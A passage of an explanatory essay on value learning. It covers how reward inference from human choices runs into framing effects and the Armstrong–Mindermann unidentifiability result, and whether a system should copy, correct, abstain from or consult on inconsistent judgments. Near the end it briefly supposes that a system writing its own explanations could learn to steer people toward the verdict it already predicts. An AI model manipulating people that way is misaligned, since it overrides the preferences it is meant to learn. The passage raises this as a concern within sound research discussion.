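The number *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If *β* is 0, she chooses at random, and as *β* grows, her error rate approaches zero. With rewards of 3 and 1 and a *β* of 1, Anna would side with the five 88 percent of the time. Developers of large language models use the same formula when they train a model on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

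A value learner uses the formula to infer rewards from choices. If Anna sides with the five on 8 occasions out of 10, then *β* times the difference in reward is about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 8/2). Doubling *β* and halving the difference fits equally well, so her choices don't show whether she has a strong preference and is careless or has a weaker preference and is careful. This does little harm, since saving the five has the higher reward either way.

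A more serious problem is that the model treats every inconsistency as random noise. It assumes errors are more likely when two options are close in value, but it includes no other cause of error. If Anna sided with the first patient on the only two days when she was angry, the learner would reach the same conclusion as if those two days had nothing in common.

Suppose Ben faces the disease problem ten times in each wording. He always takes the sure programme when he reads about lives saved and the gamble when he reads about deaths. If rewards depend only on who lives and who dies, each option has been chosen ten times, and the learner infers that Ben values them equally. But someone who was indifferent would produce this exact pattern only about once in a million attempts.

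Errors that are systematic and frequent can make the learner get a person's values backwards. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A learner that assumes errors are random will predict the smoking well and conclude that the person wants to smoke.

### Any values fit any behaviour

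Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a value learner trying to infer both the choice model and the reward function cannot determine both from observation, even if it knows what the person would do in every situation. They represent the choice model as a function *p* that turns a reward function *R* into behaviour. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with a person's actual behaviour *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

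Their first theorem is that for any behaviour *π* and any reward function *R*, some choice model *p* makes the two compatible. The one-line proof is to let *p* produce *π* whatever *R* is. A woman who has spent her life nursing the sick might value nothing but their suffering, if her choice model leads her to nurse them regardless of her values. Watching her for longer would not help, because the learner already knows everything she would do.

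This sounds like a trick, and scientists usually deal with tricks of this kind by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Kripke's skaddition, for example, looks more complicated than addition. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't solve the problem here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute the person's behaviour by applying *p* to *R*, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come very close to this minimum, because they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour:

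- The person values nothing, and her choice model produces her behaviour anyway.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and always picks the option with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a reward of −1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and always picks the option with the lowest immediate reward.

A value learner can explain the same judgments by assuming that a person always picks the option with the highest reward, always picks the one with the lowest, or values nothing. Under the first and third assumptions none of her judgments are errors, and under the second all of them are.

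Favouring simplicity also fails to separate a sensible pair of reward function and choice model from its reverse. Suppose we multiply all the rewards in any compatible pair by −1 and change the choice model so that it treats each reward function as the old model treated its negative. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program is only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair we would regard as right is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the size of every human bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They present this as a conjecture, since proving it would require an exact definition of the right pair. But their conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the absurd pairs are already so close to the minimum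 complexity that the right pair could at best be very slightly simpler.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest description. But to do that, they would already have to know which pair is right.

### Four explanations of Ben's choices

Ben's choices in the disease problem fit at least four combinations of values and choice model:

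| What Ben values more | How he chooses | Where he errs |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | Picks the worse option when he reads about lives saved, and the better one when he reads about deaths | Lives-saved wording |
| The sure programme | Picks the better option when he reads about lives saved, and the worse one when he reads about deaths | Deaths wording |
| The sure programme if the wording is about lives saved, the gamble if it is about deaths | Always picks the better option | Nowhere |
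| The gamble if the wording is about lives saved, the sure programme if it is about deaths | Always picks the worse option | Everywhere |

These explanations matter if the value learner has to choose a programme for Ben in a real epidemic. If he values the gamble more, the learner should choose the gamble, and if he values the sure programme more, it should choose that. If his values depend on the wording, the right choice depends on how someone describes the epidemic. And if he always picks the worse option, the learner should choose the programme he would reject.

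If we assume that people mostly choose what they value, we can rule out the explanation that Ben always picks the option he values less. But this assumption most favours the explanation that he never errs and his values depend on the wording. A defender of moral competence will object that wording can't matter morally, but Ben's choices don't show that he agrees.

Even if we exclude values that depend on wording, we still have to decide which wording caused Ben's error. The two remaining explanations are the reverse of each other in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If we swap Ben's values, a choice model in which he errs when outcomes are described as lives saved has to become one in which he errs when they are described as deaths. Simplicity therefore gives us no reason to prefer either explanation. Nor does the assumption that people mostly choose well, because Ben chooses well half the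 time under both.

We could also show Ben the two descriptions side by side. If he then takes the sure programme, he might value it and choose well when he sees both descriptions, or he might value the gamble and choose badly when he sees both. Most of us would say that people choose better when they see both, but this is another assumption we bring to his choices.

The observer also doesn't know what Ben believes. If he reads "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", as Mandel suggested, he could have the same values throughout and make no errors in pursuing them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the study of ambiguous rewards to cases like this, where the observer is also uncertain how the agent thinks the world works.

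A value learner also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. It can't deduce these from observation alone. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some of these assumptions.

Evidence from inside a person's head might help, because the theorem is only about behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have inferred from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have inferred from his confidence that she probably will. If we could read the procedure in her mind, we could see which explanation was right. But we would first have to know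 which parts of the procedure represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner, which is itself a hard problem with a human brain.

### Early attempts to add assumptions

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had already tried to infer a person's biases and preferences together, but they considered only a short list of possible biases and false beliefs. One bias was hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to rewards that come soon. In their formula, a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. If *k* is 1, $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more to the person than $100 in 30 days (3.4 against 3.2). But on the thirtieth day, $100 now is worth far more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), so the person takes the $100 despite having earlier preferred the $110.

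In an example from Evans and colleagues, someone eats at a doughnut shop on two days out of three. On the other day he takes a long detour to avoid the shop and eats at a vegetarian café. A learner that assumes random noise concludes that he prefers doughnuts. Their model, which allows for temptation, gave a 59 percent probability that he prefers the café. Of 50 people who judged the same case, 54 percent agreed, but the margin of error was 7 points, so this is not a clear majority.

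The comparison shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but it doesn't show that either the model or people are right about the man. In the model, his preference also means what he would want if nearness made no difference. Someone could instead hold that he wants doughnuts and only likes to think of himself as a man who eats vegetables.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid listing biases in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated agents with various biases planned routes through a grid, where some squares carried rewards or penalties. They had to add assumptions because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result. They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar grids, and also either that the agent is close to rational or that the learner is given the agent's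 rewards in some of the grids.

To test each method, they planned the best route according to the inferred rewards and measured how much of the true reward it collected:

| Method | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Learn the bias, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the bias, starting from a rational agent | 86.4% |
| Assume the exponential choice model | 79.7% |
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
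| Learn the bias, with no starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the bias worked better than either fixed assumption, but the neural network was an imperfect planner. When the agent was rational, an exact model of planning obtained 98 percent of the reward, compared with about 87 percent for the learned models.

The last row demonstrates Armstrong and Mindermann's point in practice. With no starting point, the learner found almost nothing that the agents valued, yet it predicted their moves better than the other methods did. It predicted 72 percent of a perfectly rational agent's moves in new grids, compared with 64 percent for the same method with a rational starting point. A learner can therefore predict behaviour accurately without having found a person's values.

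Researchers could use known rewards on Ben by studying how wording affects his bets for money, since they can safely assume that he would rather have more money than less. They could then correct his choices about the disease for the same effect. But wording might affect the two kinds of choice differently. Shah and colleagues themselves call it a strong assumption that people have the same biases in different tasks.

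### When the bias is known

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person can reveal more about her values than a rational one if the learner has the right model of her irrationality. One of their examples is a driver approaching a gap between two cars. A rational driver merges into the gap whether she cares a lot about speed or only a little, so merging doesn't show how much she cares. A short-sighted driver merges if she cares little about speed, but starts to overtake if she cares a lot. A learner that knows she is short-sighted can work out from her behaviour how much speed matters to her.

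When Chan and colleagues' learner assumed that a simulated person's errors were random noise, but she had a systematic bias, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. It was often enough for the learner to assume the right type of bias and roughly the right strength.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because researchers cannot directly observe a real person's reward function to check whether they inferred it correctly. Researchers could ask participants what they value, but the same irrationalities that affect participants' choices may also affect their answers. Chan and colleagues note that experimenters who were wrong about those irrationalities would stay wrong about the participants' preferences.

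In the disease problem, it isn't enough to know the type of bias. Suppose a learner treats everyone in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment as having the same values, and correctly assumes that the wording pushes people one way or the other. It adds a term for this push to the exponential model:

P(sure programme) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*v* + *w*)))

Here *v* is *β* times the extra reward of the sure programme, and *w* is the push from whichever wording the person reads. The experiment supplies two figures, 72 percent and 22 percent, but the learner has three unknowns, because each wording can have its own push. It has to assume something about the pushes before it can estimate *v*:

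| Assumption | Estimate of *v* | Share who would choose the sure programme without any push |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lives-saved wording pushes people | −1.27 | 22% |
| Only the deaths wording pushes people | 0.94 | 72% |
| Both push equally, in opposite directions | −0.16 | 46% |

All three versions reproduce the experiment exactly. The learner could conclude that people favour the gamble, that they favour the sure programme, or that they are close to indifferent. A larger experiment with the same two wordings would not help it decide.

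### Identifiability and misspecification

Later research has made it clearer which of these ambiguities are harmless. A learner with the right choice model can often find out most of what it needs. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that, under the exponential model, a person's behaviour over a series of decisions determines her rewards except for one kind of adjustment. That adjustment amounts to adding a reward when she enters a situation and subtracting it when she leaves. It doesn't change which actions are best for her, as long as the consequences of her actions stay the same.

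How much a learner can find out also depends on which choice model people follow. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two models of how people judge short stretches of behaviour, such as a few seconds of driving. On the usual model, people add up the rewards within each stretch. A car speeding towards a wall then looks better than one that escapes a crash with a scrape, because it hasn't hit anything yet. On the alternative model, people judge how far each stretch falls short of the best possible decisions. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons always reveal an equivalent reward function if people follow the alternative model, but sometimes fail to if they follow the usual one. The alternative also predicted real people's comparisons better. However, it assumes that people can recognize good decisions,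 which is in doubt when their judgments conflict.

When the choice model is wrong, the learner may give no sign of it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the inferred reward is then still well defined but need not be the person's own. With Ben, the exponential model would give the definite answer that he is indifferent, and more choices of the same kind would only make the estimate more precise. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, gives the example of a learner that concludes someone likes staying at home when in fact she has children to look after or no transport she can use.

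Skalse and Abate studied how wrong a choice model can be before the inferred rewards become unreliable. They found that common models give unreliable results if they are wrong about how much a person discounts the future. Their work also strengthens the case against relying on simplicity. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour under the assumed choice model, any fixed rule for choosing between them, including a preference for simplicity, will give the same answer whichever is true, so it will be wrong in at least one case. They show that such a rule can at most halve the largest possible error, by picking something in between.

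A more cautious learner would answer only questions on which all the reward functions compatible with the data agree. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that data can answer some such questions even though they do not determine the reward function. But this works only if the learner has already settled on a choice model. If it allows every choice model, then every reward function is compatible with the data, and these functions will not agree about what Ben values.

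*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier models of human error assumed that people's way of choosing stays fixed, and instead studies people who are still learning. This approach would suit Anna if her second verdict were a change of mind, though the value learner would have to assume that she had learned something and was not just tired. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons between two options can't reveal how preferences vary within a group. For example, if each person makes one choice and half of them choose the sure programme, they may all be indifferent, or they may be split into two camps with firm and opposite views. To tell the difference, people would have to rank at least three options.

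### Giving less weight to biased answers

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let *β* vary between answers. A language model estimates the probability *D* that a cognitive bias influenced a person's answer, and the system sets *β* to 1/(1 + exp(−*k*(*θ* − *D*))), where *θ* is a threshold and *k* determines how sharply *β* falls as *D* passes *θ*. If *θ* is 0.5 and *k* is 10, an answer with a 10 percent probability of bias gets a *β* of 0.98, and one with a 90 percent probability gets 0.02. The system therefore gives the second answer almost no weight when it estimates the reward function.

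Horter and colleagues tested this on questions such as the Linda problem. Participants read that Linda was a politically active philosophy student, and most judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Although the training data contained three biased answers for every correct one, language models trained with the method preferred biased answers significantly less often than models trained in the usual way.

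Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences which bias can obscure, much as a defender of moral competence assumes that Anna has a single underlying verdict. Their method also requires knowing which answers are biased. For some biases, the language model used to detect bias tended to point to the wrong answer, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to learn when to reverse its estimates. They could write those labels because the questions had correct answers. Probability theory determines the correct answer about Linda, but not whether Ben should take the gamble, because both programmes save 200 people on average.

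## Whether a value learner should correct human judgments

Suppose a hospital wants a value learner to advise its staff on cases like the nurse's, and has the public's answers to learn from. In the example with two wordings, 62 percent of the answers allowed the nurse to break her promise when the description emphasized the five patients she would save. Only 44 percent did when it emphasized the patient she would let die. The hospital could adopt any of four policies:

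- Copying: the system reproduces people's judgments as they gave them.
- Correction: the system estimates what people would judge without ignorance or interference, and follows that.
- Abstention: the system treats the conflict as uncertainty about what people value, and gives advice only where the uncertainty makes no difference.
- Consultation: the hospital shows people that their answers conflict, and the system follows whatever they endorse afterwards.

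Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish values from errors, so every policy, even copying human judgments, needs some assumption about which judgments to trust.

### Copying people's judgments

Copying people's judgments is appealing because the hospital doesn't have to overrule anyone. But the hospital has to choose how to word the question, and the wording determines whether the system learns that most people approve or that most disapprove.

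The hospital could give each wording to half the people, which would yield 53 percent approval. This isn't neutral either, because mixing two wordings evenly pulls the result of a vote towards 50 percent, as the economists Goldin and Reck (2018) point out in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. Suppose that half the voters would support a proposal under either wording, 20 percent would oppose it under either, and 30 percent would follow the wording. Support is then 80 percent under one wording and 50 percent under the other, an average of 65 percent. Among the voters whose answer doesn't depend on the wording, support is 71 percent. If the proposal needs a two-thirds majority, it fails when the wordings are mixed, even though it would pass if only those voters were counted.

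Copying human judgments also preserves any bias shared by the people who supply them. A system that learned about fairness only from claimants like the injured motorcyclist would also learn their self-serving bias.

Systems that learn from people can end up with stronger biases than people have. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave the same dilemmas to language models and to samples of people. When a moral rule conflicted with the balance of harms and benefits, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", a bias that people didn't share. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether the nurse may break her promise and when asked whether she must keep it. Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

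Comparisons of models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots suggested that this training was the likely source of the biases. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study and may behave differently. But the result shows that developers can't assume a system's moral biases are just those of the people it learned from.

### Extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most ambitious proposal for correction in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Handing Fred box A follows his decision, while handing him box B follows what Yudkowsky calls his volition. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should begin by working out the volition of humankind, which is what people would want if they "knew more,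 thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, as far as their wishes would then agree.

In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and gives as his reason that Steve hurts people. Suppose an AI could read Fred's mind and found that his real motive was hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. A defender of moral competence could agree and call the decision a performance error caused by hatred.

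The two kinds of correction can give different results for the clansman who pities strangers only when he is exhausted. Correction towards his competence would remove the pity. Extrapolation might preserve it, if he would come to condemn the ferryman after learning more and living among strangers. This makes extrapolation more attractive morally, but it is also much harder to check, because the system has to predict how he would judge after changes that haven't happened.

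Yudkowsky described three problems with predicting a person's extrapolated wishes. "Spread" is how unpredictable they are, "muddle" is how much they contradict one another, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as she is now. Anna's verdicts on the nurse look like muddle, and if a week's reflection could lead her to either verdict, there is also spread. When there is too much spread or muddle, Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to stop guessing and either call a programmer or shut itself down.

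He also thought, at least at first, that an AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so his version of correction would often have the AI refrain from acting. Suppose our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He wrote that this might justify protecting the cheesecakes we have, but not encouraging people to fill their lives with them.

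Yudkowsky would allow friends much less room to correct each other's judgments. He thought that we are bad at predicting what other people would want and too fond of interfering in their lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer. Yudkowsky held that different precautions apply to an AI, which might predict people better than their friends do. But Fred would have no way to tell whether it did. If the system can dismiss his protest on the grounds that he would agree after years of education, the protest no longer counts against its prediction. The prediction then has the same fault as a theory of competence that can dismiss any judgment as an error.

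The designers' values could also enter through how they define extrapolating a person's preferences. Yudkowsky admitted that the programmers have to choose an initial definition, and that different reasonable choices might lead to different results. He hoped the system would use the initial definition to find out which definition people would prefer, but people's extrapolated preferences about definitions also depend on the initial one. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems, that the plan would be very difficult to carry out and that human values may not converge. Yudkowsky did not treat the proposal as settled, and called his essay obsolete in its own text.

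### Informed and unbiased judgments

Jana Schaich Borg, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer make a more modest proposal in their book *Moral AI* (2024). They want a system to learn how people judge particular kinds of cases, such as decisions about which patient should get a kidney, and then to predict what those people would judge if they were informed and unbiased. The system doesn't have to predict how anyone's character would develop.

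Errors caused by missing information are easier to correct. If a surgeon chose a patient without knowing that the transplant would almost certainly fail, few people would want a system to learn from that choice. Some biases can also be corrected. Suppose a surgeon sincerely believes that race should never matter, but her choices favour patients of her own race. A value learner can estimate how much a patient's race affects the probability that she chooses them, and set that effect to zero. She would have good reason to welcome the correction, because it makes the system's advice consistent with a principle she accepts.

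The influence of wording is harder to remove than the influence of race. Anna would surely agree that it shouldn't matter how someone describes the nurse's choice. But while a system can ignore a patient's race, it can't find out what Anna thinks about a case that nobody has described to her, and we have no reason to assume that any particular wording has zero influence. The same problem left three different estimates of people's values in the disease problem, depending on which wording we assume swayed their answers.

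The system would also have to allow for people sometimes answering the same question differently, as Boerstler and colleagues found in judgments about who should get a kidney. Asking each question several times can correct for much of this variation, but it can't provide a neutral description of the case.

### The inner rational agent

Economists have had a similar debate about consumers and patients. In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker considered a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers about risky treatments contradicted one another. They proposed fitting her answers with a model that allows for two biases, misjudging probabilities and giving extra weight to losses. The doctor would then set both biases to neutral values and choose according to the preferences that remained.

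Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that such methods treat a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this view, lapses of attention, memory and self-control belong to the shell, and the economist tries to infer what the agent inside wants. Infante and colleagues doubt that people contain anything like this agent.

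One of their examples is an experiment in which students priced a coffee mug. Those who had just received the mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while those who could choose between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap arises because people pay more attention to losses than to gains. This hardly seems a good reason to value a mug twice as highly, but we can't tell from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

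We might not learn the answer from better reasoning either. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and then someone with Joe's feelings but with perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. This idealized Joe knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may not make either option better for him overall. If they don't, he makes no mistake in following his inclination to take whichever is at the front. If a critic insists that a rational person must rank every pair of options, the idealized Joe could make up a ranking, but we would have no reason to attribute it to Joe.

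Infante and colleagues do accept correction in some cases. When several companies sell the same energy at different prices, a household that picks an expensive tariff has probably made a mistake. We can rank the tariffs by price without asking what the household thinks of them. No such ranking exists for Ben's two programmes or Anna's two verdicts.

The critique applies less well to Mikhail than to the economists. Infante and colleagues complain that economists list the ways reasoning goes wrong but never describe the correct reasoning that is supposed to produce consistent preferences. Mikhail does describe how a competence produces verdicts, by analyzing the causal structure of a case and applying the principle of double effect. But even flawless use of someone's principles might not settle every case. If Anna's principles don't settle what the nurse should do, Anna's answer could still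 depend on the wording of the case after every interfering factor was removed.

Infante and colleagues also criticized the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended a cautious form of correction. Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questioned their arguments and distinguished his position from that of the economists. He argued that we can attribute a preference for fruit to Joe without supposing that he has an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then his health and appearance matter more to him than sweets do. Joe can confirm or dispute this description. Hausman also suggested running experiments that present people's options without bias.

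Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) by adding to Joe's story. He also thinks that small pleasures matter and that life should have room for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted having to settle for fruit. If we ask him which situation shows his true self, his answer may depend on where he is at the time. Infante and colleagues also doubt that researchers can find an unbiased way to present the options, since choosing between options and pricing them both seem fair but can give opposite rankings.

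Hausman and his critics describe two different kinds of people, and surely both exist. If Joe regrets the cake even while he is standing in the cafeteria, Hausman's description fits him, and his choice resembles the slip about the keys. If his regrets change with his surroundings, Hausman's critics are right that he has no single preference to recover. Researchers can find out which is true of Joe by asking him in both places. Anna is like the Joe whose regrets change, because she would disown each verdict on the day she gave the other.

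*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends correction by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she arrived at them. This defense doesn't depend on the dubious psychology of an inner agent. But Anna could make her attitudes fit together by giving up either verdict, so the hospital would still need another reason to prefer one.

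### Choices that no wording reverses

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) offer a way to abstain only where people's choices conflict. They say that a person unambiguously chooses option *x* over option *y* if, under every "ancillary condition", she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect her choice but that a planner acting for her would treat as irrelevant, typically how the options are presented or which one is the default.

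Ben takes the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other, so he does not unambiguously choose either. Suppose a third programme would certainly save 500 people, and Ben picks it under both wordings whenever it is available. A value learner could then rank it above the other two and leave those two unranked against each other. Bernheim and Rangel accept the remaining ambiguity in exchange for a method that never overrules a person's consistent choices.

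The rankings also can't form a cycle. Suppose Ben unambiguously chose A over B, B over C and C over A. If someone offered him all three, he would have to choose one, but he never chooses any of them when the one ranked above it is available. So in any finite set of options, the learner can find at least one that no other beats.

Someone still has to decide which conditions are irrelevant. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the choice on the person's behalf. A car's colour is part of the option, because a red car is still red if a planner chooses it for the person. The time when she decides is part of her act of choosing, so the planner can treat it as an ancillary condition. The wording Ben reads is also an ancillary condition by this test, because it does not affect who lives or dies once a system chooses the programme for him.

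The test works less well for moral judgments that may depend on who acts, such as whether "John" or "you" may turn the trolley. If the agent's identity matters morally, the fact that a machine will act instead isn't enough reason to leave it out of the case.

Bernheim and Rangel also allow a planner to discard some choices before applying the rule, such as those a person made while confused or manipulated. This would give the learner more rankings, but it again requires deciding which judgments are errors. Someone who prefers *x* today and *y* tomorrow may judge better when a reward is distant, or may appreciate it properly only when it is close. Bernheim and Rangel say that patterns of choice can't show which is true.

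In practice, a single random error can prevent a system that requires perfect consistency from producing a ranking. Suppose that Anna has a settled verdict on some case but misreports it 10 percent of the time. If the hospital asks her ten times, she has about a 35 percent chance of giving the same answer every time, so the system would abstain about two times in three. The hospital would do better to estimate and remove random errors, as the true-and-error model does, before looking for reversals.

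### Estimating from people who answer consistently

Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires observations of the same person under different conditions. Goldin and Reck show what we can learn when each person answers only once. They assume that researchers assign the wordings at random, that a person's underlying preference doesn't depend on the wording, and that people who would give the same answer under both wordings are reporting that preference. They usually also assume that a wording never moves anyone away from the answer it favors. In the nurse's case, this means nobody approves only when the description emphasizes the patient she would let die.

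If all this is true, the 44 percent who approve under the discouraging wording would also approve under the encouraging one. The 38 percent who disapprove under the encouraging wording would also disapprove under the discouraging one. The other 18 percent would change their answer with the wording. Approval among people who answer consistently would therefore be 44/(44 + 38), or about 54 percent.

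We don't know what the 18 percent really think, so approval in the whole group could be anywhere from 44 percent, if they all disapprove, to 62 percent, if they all approve. The table also shows the method applied to the true-and-error model's estimates for the two wordings (70 and 40 percent).

| | Answers as given | After removing random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always approve | 44% | 40% |
| Never approve | 38% | 30% |
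| Switch with the wording | 18% | 30% |
| Approval among consistent people | 54% | 57% |
| Possible approval in the whole group | 44–62% | 40–70% |

Removing the random errors widens the range, but it can still be useful. If the hospital requires at least a third of the public to approve of nurses breaking such promises, it can go ahead, but if it requires a majority, the system should abstain.

The estimate of approval depends heavily on the assumption that no one answers against the wording's pull. If some people do, approval among consistent people is at least 54 percent, but approval in the whole group could be anywhere from 6 to 100 percent. In the extreme case, 56 percent follow the wording, 38 percent do the opposite, and only 6 percent are consistent. This is unlikely but compatible with the two percentages. Goldin and Reck note that most people could even prefer one option while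 a majority chose the other under both wordings. For example, if 45 percent approved under one wording and 40 percent under the other, as many as 85 percent might have an underlying preference to approve.

We also can't assume that the people who switch have the same views as everyone else. In Goldin and Reck's data on company pension plans, employees whose choices depended on the default were more likely than others to want to join. One remedy is to compare people who are alike in other ways. Suppose half the people answering about the nurse work in medicine, and 80 percent of them approve under one wording and 78 percent under the other. Among everyone else, 44 percent approve under the first wording and 10 percent under the second. Averaging the two groups gives the original 62 and 44 percent.

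Approval among consistent people is then 80 percent in medicine (78 out of 98) but only 15 percent elsewhere (10 out of 66). If people who switch resemble the consistent people in their own half, approval in the whole group is about 47 percent, a minority. The simple estimate from the same answers was 54 percent, a majority. It was too high because people outside medicine switched more often and were therefore underrepresented among the consistent people.

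Another remedy is to change how easily the wording sways people. Suppose a similar group has more time to answer, and approval is now 58 percent under one wording and 50 percent under the other. The share who always approve has risen from 44 to 50 percent, and the share who never approve from 38 to 42 percent. If the extra time made nobody less consistent, it made consistent 10 percent of people who would otherwise have switched with the wording, and three in five of them approve.

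But the method assumes that extra time doesn't change what people prefer, and with moral questions it might. It also needs a condition that makes people more consistent, and reflection did not make people's judgments about trolley cases depend less on the order in which they saw the cases.

Goldin and Reck's method cannot detect mistakes that people make under every wording. If Unger is right, most people judge the man with the charity letter too leniently however the story is worded, and the method would count this leniency as their real view. If the people who switch have no underlying verdict, we don't need to work out what they really think, and we could use the 54 percent approval among the people who do have a view.

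### Showing people the conflict

The statistician Leonard Savage once found a conflict in his own choices. The economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage preferred Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, which broke a rule of his own theory of rational choice. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
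|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage picks. On the other tickets, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 the same as Gamble 4. Savage therefore decided that he should prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He regarded his initial preference for Gamble 4 as an error, although he still felt its attraction.

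This is consultation at its best, because Savage saw both choices at once, could say why he gave one up, and didn't need anyone to overrule him. But someone else could study the same table and keep both choices, because Gamble 1 is the only one that makes her certain to win. She would be rejecting Savage's rule instead of her preference, and a fair consultation has to allow this. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker also recommended interviews in which clients reconsider inconsistent answers, but Infante and colleagues point out that the three assumed the client could reach preferences that obey the standard theory. An interviewer who kept asking until the answers obeyed the theory would be attributing the theory's values to the client.

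The hospital could show two groups of people both descriptions of the nurse's choice, in a different order for each group. If most people in both groups settled on the same verdict, the system would have a good reason to follow it. But if people stuck to their answer to the first description, as some of LeBoeuf and Shafir's participants did, the groups would endorse different verdicts, and the hospital should treat the difference as uncertainty.

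Someone who endorses a verdict after a consultation may have only just constructed it. This would be a serious problem for a psychologist who wanted to know what Anna's competence contained on Monday, but it matters less to the hospital. A patient's consent to an operation counts even if she had no opinion about the operation before the surgeon explained it. Similarly, the hospital could respect Anna's considered answer because she gave it with both descriptions in front of her and can withdraw it later. This is an advantage over correction, which relies on a verdict she may never give. But consultation takes time, and an unconscious patient can't take part.

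It also gives a lot of influence to whoever presents the conflict. A system that wrote its own explanations could learn which ones lead people to the verdict it already predicts. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use their account of values and choice models to define when a system manipulates someone or overrides her preferences. Roughly, it does so when it pushes her into situations where her choices serve her own values badly. Applying this definition requires knowing her values, which is what the consultation was supposed to find out. The hospital could at least have people who disagree about the nurse write the explanations, and check whether the verdicts depend on whose explanation people read.
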